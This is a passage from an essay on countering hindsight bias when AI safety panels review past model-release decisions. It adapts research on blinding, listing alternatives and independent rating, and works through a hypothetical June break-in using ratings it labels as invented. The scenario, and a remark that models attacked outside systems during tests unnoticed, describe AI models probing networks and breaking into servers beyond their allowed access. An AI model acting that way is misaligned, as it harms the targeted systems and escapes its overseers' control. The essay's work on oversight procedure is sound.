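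For people working alone, the remedy for hindsight bias with the best record is to write down reasons why events might have turned out differently. Slovic and Fischhoff found in 1977 that this reduced hindsight bias about the results of scientific studies. Roese and Vohs describe a 1988 experiment in which Arkes and colleagues told clinicians the correct diagnosis of a case. Clinicians who also had to give a reason why each competing diagnosis might have been true still showed some bias, but less than the others.

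Asking people for too many reasons an event could have turned out differently can make hindsight bias worse. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker gave 79 students a version of Fischhoff's passage about the Gurkha war. Some students learned which side had supposedly won, then listed ways the other side could have won.

| What the students did | Average probability given to the reported winner |
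|---|---|
| Read no result | 48% |
| Read the result | 58% |
| Read the result and listed two ways it could have gone differently | 54% |
| Read the result and tried to list ten | 68% |

Students asked to list ten ways the losing side could have won managed nearly nine on average but found it hard, and apparently concluded that the losing side had never had much chance. *Debiasing the hindsight bias* reports the same problem when people listed 12 ways that a football game or the 2000 American presidential election could have gone differently. The problem disappeared among participants who blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge.

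Roese and Vohs therefore recommend no more than two or three alternatives. But the table is weak evidence that listing two helps, because the difference between 54% and 58% was not significant with about 20 students in each group. Results for professionals are also unclear. Gordon reports that the technique failed in a 1997 experiment with judges evaluating auditors, but Roese and Vohs cite the same experiment in its favor. In the one known test with groups, Choi and Choi found that considering alternatives did not remove the groups' extra bias. Writing two reasons takes only a few minutes, so a panel has little to lose by trying it. Members should do it alone, before anyone offers a convincing explanation of the break-in.

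### Records and rules made in advance

If the board has a written estimate from March, it doesn't have to rely on memory. Gordon describes two studies in which people recalled their earlier predictions with less hindsight bias if they got back the notes they had made at the time. The notes may simply have jogged their memories, so it isn't clear that they would help a reviewer judge someone else's decision.

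Gordon also cites an experiment in which a longer description of an event produced more hindsight bias than a short one, presumably because it gave people more facts to fit to the outcome. A review file should therefore contain the information the March team had and none of the explanations people added in July.

Dated records can also limit the effect of known outcomes. In an experiment that Roese and Vohs describe, people watched an event unfold and repeatedly estimated how it would end. Afterwards they remembered well how their confidence had grown, but thought it had happened earlier than it did. The July panel could likewise be right that the testers became worried about the network probing but wrong to think this happened before the release, and a dated message would settle the question.

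Vivid reconstructions risk more hindsight bias than text does. Roese and Vohs report that a computer animation of a road accident more than doubled hindsight bias compared with text and a diagram. Reviewers judging the March decision should therefore read the log rather than watch a replay of the attack.

Rules set in advance can keep a known outcome from changing a verdict, even when it changes the estimate behind that verdict. Gordon describes a 2011 study of American judges by Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich. Knowing what a police search had found changed the judges' estimates of how likely the search had been to find evidence, but hardly changed their rulings on whether it was legal. Gordon suggests this is because judges rule on some searches beforehand, when the police apply for a warrant, and develop rules of thumb that they also use when they review searches afterwards.

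An AI safety board could do the same with release criteria. Suppose the company's rule in March was to delay any model that probed a network in more than 2% of test runs. In July, anyone can check whether the team followed the rule without guessing how dangerous the model looked in March. But such rules only cover dangers that someone thought of. They are also better for judging conduct than for learning, because an incident may show that the 2% limit was wrong.

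### Keeping the outcome from reviewers

*Blinding* means withholding the outcome from reviewers until they have recorded a judgment. It doesn't rely on people's ability to ignore what they know.

Courts do part of this in split trials, by withholding evidence about damages until jurors have decided who was at fault. In the mock-trial experiment by Horowitz and Bordens that Peters cites in favor of this practice, however, plaintiffs who won received larger awards when the trial was split. Perhaps only the stronger cases reached the second stage, or jurors who had already decided against a defendant felt freer to award more. A company that judges blame separately from present danger should check whether doing so leads it to impose harsher restrictions.

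Semelka, Ryan and colleagues (2010), in *Objective Determination of Standard of Care*, went further and hid the whole lawsuit from reviewers. A radiologist had read a CT scan of a patient's spine after a major accident and had not reported three injuries that four expert witnesses for the patient later identified. The researchers mixed this scan with five others, to look like an ordinary emergency caseload, and sent all six to 31 radiologists who knew nothing of the case.

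| Finding by the expert witnesses | Blinded radiologists who reported it |
|---|---|
| Fracture of one vertebra (T3) | 0 of 31 |
| Fracture of another vertebra (T10) | 19 of 31 |
| 1 mm widening of the joints at T10 | 0 of 31 |

According to Live Science's *Use of Expert Testimony Questioned in Malpractice*, the lawsuit depended mainly on the widening. The other scans showed that the readers were competent, since all 31 found three obvious problems on one scan and 30 read a similar accident case correctly. Without those scans, the patient's lawyers could have said that the readers were careless.

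Even so, the study doesn't establish how much of the difference was due to hindsight. The witnesses knew about the injury, but their side was also paying them, and they may have been unusually skilled. There was only one disputed scan, and no randomly chosen group read it knowing the outcome. None of the 31 radiologists noticed the widening, but a sample that small is compatible with as many as 9% of radiologists noticing it. The 31 all worked alone, so the study doesn't show what a blinded panel would have concluded after talking.

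Reviewers can also be blinded to who requested the review. In Robertson and Yokum's *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, the expert in a malpractice trial did not know which side had asked for an opinion. An AI company could similarly use an intermediary so that outside reviewers don't know whether the request came from the team that approved the release or from its critics.

### Releasing the file in stages

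Sometimes reviewers need information that could bias them. Forensic scientists have a procedure for this called linear sequential unmasking. A fingerprint examiner first studies the print from the crime scene and writes down its features, and only then sees the suspect's print. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains that examiners may then change their analysis, within limits, but must document the change. It also describes evidence line-ups, in which the examiner has to pick the matching print from several.

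The FBI moved towards working in this order after its fingerprint examiners wrongly linked an American lawyer, Brandon Mayfield, to the 2004 Madrid train bombings. *Biased and Biasing* connects the change to an official finding that circular reasoning had contributed to the mistake. The examiners had used Mayfield's prints to help interpret the print from the crime scene. A panel's reasoning is similarly circular when it uses the break-in to decide which line of the March log was the warning, then cites that line to show that the break-in was foreseeable.

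*Evaluating the validity of testimony* gives three criteria for ordering the information an expert sees: its relevance, its objectivity, and how likely it is to bias the expert. Reviewers of the March release would see the raw test logs first, then the testers' messages, then outside information available in March, and finally the outcome. This is not direct evidence about hindsight bias, because the biasing information in forensic work, such as a suspect's fingerprint, is not an outcome. The procedure is still useful because it leaves a record of how much each new piece of information changed a reviewer's mind. It requires a coordinator who controls the file and takes no part in the judgment.

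### Rating alone, and then disagreeing

Independent ratings preserve what each member thought before discussion, though they don't remove a bias the members share. Duggan, Reicher and Shetty (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, had six radiologists read 1,100 chest X-rays alone before any panel discussion, which made it possible to compare single readers, majority votes and discussion. A safety board that kept the same records would gradually learn how it turns individual judgments into decisions, even if that differs from its written rules.

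Members could also predict how many of their colleagues will agree with them. Bang and Frith describe a method that chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted, which has outperformed both majority voting and giving more weight to confident members. Suppose three of the five July reviewers say "unsafe", but the five had expected, on average, that 90% of the panel would say it. "Safe" then has 40% of the votes instead of the expected 10%, so this method would choose it. The method might correct for the influence of a headline that everyone has read, but nobody seems to have tried it on hindsight bias.

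Real disagreement appears to help groups more than assigned disagreement. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) tested 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Some groups contained members who already disagreed, and some used a devil's advocate, a person assigned to argue against the group's preference. Real disagreement did more to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their favorite option. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave 135 groups a hiring decision that required them to pool their information to find the best candidate. Groups that began in agreement on the wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one, but groups that began divided did better, even if none of their members had started with the right answer.

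An assigned critic is probably still better than none. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 review by Schwenk, which found that individuals who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than those who did not. However, other experiments suggest that people may respond to an assigned critic by thinking of more arguments for their original view.

A short exercise before a meeting can also change how a group thinks. In *From Thinking About What Might Have Been to Sharing What We Know*, Galinsky and Kray gave three-person groups of business students a murder mystery, with important clues divided among the members. Each group first spent five minutes on an unrelated story about a woman at a rock concert. In one version, she had moved to a better seat just before her old one won a prize. About 66% of the groups that read this version named the right suspect, compared with 23% of those that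 read a version without the near win. The near-win groups also discussed more of the clues that only one member had.

The difference is large, but the percentages come from only 28 groups (apparently 10 of 15 versus 3 of 13). The task also had a right answer and didn't measure hindsight bias. After an AI incident, reviewers thinking about what might have been could easily think "if only they had held the release", which might increase blame. The method should be tested before any panel relies on it.

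Galinsky and Kray also review simpler ways to get groups to share information that only one member has. Making groups larger generally didn't help, and neither did having members exchange information before they started judging. Making a group justify its decision to someone else made the problem worse. Presenting the task as a problem with a correct answer did help. A chair could therefore start with a factual question, such as how many harmless models had probed a network in testing, before asking whether the March team was careless.

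### A procedure for an AI safety panel

Nobody appears to have tested these methods together. The table sets out a procedure that combines them and gives the main evidence for each step.

| Step | Main evidence | Did the tests use groups? |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, members privately record a probability, their reasons and the release criteria | Notes reduced bias in recall, and judges ruled consistently on police searches | No |
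| After an incident, people who have not heard of it rate the original file, mixed with others | Blinded radiologists did not confirm two of the expert witnesses' three findings | No |
| Informed members write two ways things could have gone differently, then rate the same files alone | Listing reasons reduced bias in individuals | Mostly not, and the bias persisted in the one group test |
| Somebody who really disagrees joins the discussion | Groups with real dissent searched more evenly and decided better | Yes, but not on hindsight bias |
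| The panel reports separately on present risk and the past decision | Defendants won more often in split trials | Yes, mock juries |
| The company fixes the voting rule in advance, for the expected range of opinion | Publicity swayed juries more than jurors in balanced cases and less in one-sided ones | Yes, mock juries |
| Near misses and some uneventful releases go through the same steps | People rated a manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success | No |

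Most of the steps therefore rest on research with individuals, or on group research about something other than hindsight. This is a good reason for a company to build into the procedure a way to measure whether it works.

### The June break-in, step by step

In March, the five board members separately estimate the chance of a serious incident in the first three months. Their estimates are the same as in the forecasting example, with a median of 10% and one member at 40%. Each member also gives two reasons why their estimate could be too high and two why it could be too low. The member who estimated 40% writes that the model was never connected to a live network during testing. Software then saves the complete file, so nobody can later choose which parts to keep.

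The company cuts off the model's network access the same day it learns of the break-in in June. Blinding takes weeks, but the emergency response doesn't have to wait for it, because only the review of the March decision needs blinding. Within two days, the members use everything they know to estimate the chance of another serious incident over the next three months if the company restored access. They write down 30%, 35%, 40%, 45% and 50%, and the company keeps the restriction.

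However, the members should not wait long to judge the March decision. Roese and Vohs note that hindsight bias grows with time, and suggest that the best moment to judge may be a few hours after an event, once people have calmed down but still remember the details. The five members therefore rate the March file in the same week, before the investigator has written the report.

The coordinator removes names and dates from the March file and mixes it with five others. Four are from uneventful releases, and one is from a release that the company stopped because of an obvious fault. The five informed members and five outside testers who haven't heard about the break-in rate all six files. The five added files are old enough that neither group knows what happened, and the coordinator doesn't say whether any of the releases went wrong. For each file, raters estimate how likely a serious incident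 had looked in the first three months and score the decision from 1 to 10, where 5 or below means unsound. To check that they notice an obvious fault, the coordinator has them score a decision to go ahead with the stopped release, and all ten notice the fault.

The invented ratings are:

| | Blinded raters | Informed members |
|---|---|---|
| March file, chance of a serious incident, rated alone | 5, 10, 10, 15, 20 (average 12%) | 15, 20, 25, 30, 35 (average 25%) |
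| Same question, average for the four uneventful releases | 11% | 14% |
| March file, quality of the decision, rated alone | 5, 6, 6, 7, 8 (average 6.4) | 3, 4, 5, 6, 6 (average 4.8) |
| Same question, average for the four uneventful releases | 6.5 | 6.1 |
| March file, chance agreed after each group's discussion | 11% | 30% |

The informed members rated the risk 13 points higher than the blinded raters did. They also rated it 3 points higher on the files whose outcomes neither group knew, so they are a little more pessimistic in general. The remaining 10 points or so seem to come from knowing about the break-in. By the same calculation, they marked the decision down by about 1.2 points (1.6 minus 0.4), a realistic size that is close to the gap van Sassen and colleagues found among supervisors grading trainees.

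Information available in March accounts for about 4 of the 10 points. One informed member points out that the March team could have read a case, published by another laboratory in January, in which the same probing ended in an attack. The coordinator shows this case to the blinded raters, still without telling them what happened in June, and their average rises from 12% to 16%. The other 6 points are unexplained, and the informed members now have to either name another fact that was knowable in March or accept that the outcome has probably influenced them.

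Finally, the coordinator tells the blinded raters about the break-in and asks them again how likely it had looked in March. If their average rises from 16% to 21%, the five-point rise is a second measure of the effect, this time in the same people. It may understate the effect, because people who remember their first answer tend to stick to it, as Baron and Hershey's students did.

With only five raters on each side, the 13-point gap has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. One review can therefore show that the ratings are probably distorted, but not precisely by how much. A company would need to combine results from several reviews before adjusting anyone's ratings by a fixed amount.

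The last row of the table shows how discussion changed the gap between the two groups. The gap grew from 13 points to 19, so in this case discussion amplified the effect of the outcome. Discussion might also have made the informed members more pessimistic about every file, which they could check by discussing one or two of the uneventful ones. Researchers have yet to make a comparison much like this one with enough real panels, but a company could collect the data during its ordinary reviews.

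After both groups have given their agreed figures, the blinded rater who scored the decision 8 joins the informed members' meeting. The rater arrived at that score honestly and can defend it, which an appointed devil's advocate might find harder. The rater says that three of the four uneventful releases also had network probing in their logs. The informed members had read the same files, but none had thought to mention it.

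### Turning the ratings into findings

Three of the five informed members scored the March decision 5 or below, compared with one of the five blinded raters. The groups' average scores differed by 1.6 points, but a majority vote in each group would have produced opposite verdicts, with the informed members calling the release unsound and the blinded raters calling it sound.

In the company's past reviews of close decisions, members usually split three to two or four to one, and majority voting exaggerates a bias when opinion is that evenly divided. For these decisions, the company therefore publishes the median score and the full range. For decisions that almost everyone supports, it uses a majority vote, because allowing a single member to veto would make those findings much more sensitive to the outcome. It wrote both rules before June so that nobody could choose between them to get a preferred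 answer.

The finding on the past decision, based on the blinded raters' scores, is that the release was sound on the evidence in the file (median 6, range 5 to 8) but that the team should have known about the January case. The finding on present risk, based on the informed members' estimates, is that the model should stay off the network. Someone reading both would see that the company can restrict a model without blaming the people who released it.

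Suppose the model had entered the server in June but found nothing it could damage. The March file and the blinded raters' scores would be the same. Only the informed members might have scored the team differently, perhaps giving it a 7 because no harm was done. If so, the procedure would have exposed undeserved credit, just as it exposed undeserved blame. This is the practical reason to review near misses and a random sample of uneventful releases by the same rules.

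### Famous incidents and scarce experts

Nearly everyone qualified to rate an AI model's test log will have read about a serious incident within days of it happening. The coordinator can disguise the file, as Israeli instructors do with the intelligence reports from 1973, and can ask raters afterwards whether they recognised it. Asking them to guess which file led to an incident is a less reliable check. If the raters were guessing at random, the chance of four or more of the five picking the March file would be about 1 in 300. But they might also pick it because its contents looked the most dangerous, which would itself be a finding.

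A better solution is to collect the blinded ratings before anyone knows the outcome. Two outside testers could rate every release file in its first week. At two hours per file, ten releases a year would take 40 hours in total, compared with 120 hours for ten people to rate six files after an incident. Two raters give a noisier result than five, but later news can't influence their ratings, which would also cover the releases that never cause trouble.

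Experts are scarce, and the people who know a system best have often worked on it. Familiarity can help reviewers, but Gordon argues that knowing a case in great detail may strengthen hindsight bias because it gives them more material for a convincing story. Gordon suggests using a neutral analyst where data on similar cases are available. AI companies could lend each other reviewers, though they would have to share confidential files. A language model whose training data ended before the incident could add another blinded rating at little cost, if it is capable enough to interpret the log.

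If no blinded raters are available, the panel can start from the record of similar cases. Gordon adapts a method that Kahneman and Tversky proposed for correcting predictions. The panel would choose a set of comparable releases, find out how many led to a serious incident, and make its own estimate. It would then move that estimate towards the rate for comparable releases, and move it further if its past judgments had predicted events poorly. If 4 of 50 comparable releases had led to an incident, the starting point would be 8%, and a panel that estimated 25% would have to explain the difference. Hindsight can still affect which releases people consider comparable, and Gordon found no test of the method on hindsight bias.

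### Protecting reasonable decisions without shielding careless ones

A procedure that removes hindsight will usually help the people who made the decision, and some of them may not deserve it. Peters raised this objection to similar proposals for American courts. Most people with a valid claim never sue. In one New York study, there was only one malpractice claim for every 7.6 negligent injuries. Even if every claim had succeeded, careless doctors and their insurers would have been liable for only about 13% of those injuries. If hindsight bias makes juries too harsh, it may partly make up for the injuries that never lead to a claim. Removing only the bias could then leave people with too little reason to be careful.

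The argument also applies to AI. Before July 2026, models had attacked outside systems during tests for months without anybody noticing. A developer that expects most of its mistakes to go undetected might need the fear of a harsh review to make it careful.

But harsh reviews after incidents are a poor way to provide that pressure, because the punishment depends on luck. A careful team with one unlucky release would suffer more than a careless team with ten lucky ones. Blinded review of a random sample of releases puts pressure on both teams in proportion to how they made their decisions. The objection is therefore strong against a company that blinds its incident reviews but skips reviews of uneventful releases, because it would get the protection of blinding without the reviews that could embarrass it.

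Blinded raters can also be too forgiving because they share the habits of their profession. The 31 radiologists show what an ordinary radiologist would have reported, but a court may still decide that ordinary practice isn't good enough. If every tester in the industry ignores network probing, five blinded testers will ignore it too. Reviewers therefore need to ask separately whether the usual standard was reasonable, and an incident can be legitimate evidence on that question. If the standard was too low, the release criteria for the next model should change. This should count against the March team only if the team had reason to know in March that the standard was too low.

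Peters recommends trying even-handed changes before any that mainly favor defendants. His list includes split trials, letting jurors take notes and ask questions, unanimous verdicts, and discussing the facts before the first vote. Discussing the facts first conflicts slightly with having members rate alone, because their opinions will no longer be independent. A panel can do both if members record private ratings, then discuss the facts, and only then take a formal vote.

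### Existing AI reviews compared with this procedure

The procedure would fit within the 2025 safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, because it changes what reviewers do before they advise, and the same people would still make the decision. If OpenAI's leaders received each member's private rating along with the advisory group's recommendation, they could see, for example, that the group had split three to two.

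Anthropic's regular risk reports are a good place for blinded reviews of uneventful releases. The company would need to save the original file at each release and have people outside the release team rate it.

METR's investigators know how Anthropic's incidents turned out, but they could send disguised files to a few outside raters before writing their conclusions. The two teams that investigated the AISI incident could have done the same.

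In medicine, PSNet advises withholding the outcome from an independent panel, which is closer to this procedure than any of these AI reviews. AI companies can follow this advice more easily than hospitals because a model's test log is already a file that they can copy, disguise and send to someone else, while a hospital has to reconstruct what a doctor saw and heard at the bedside.
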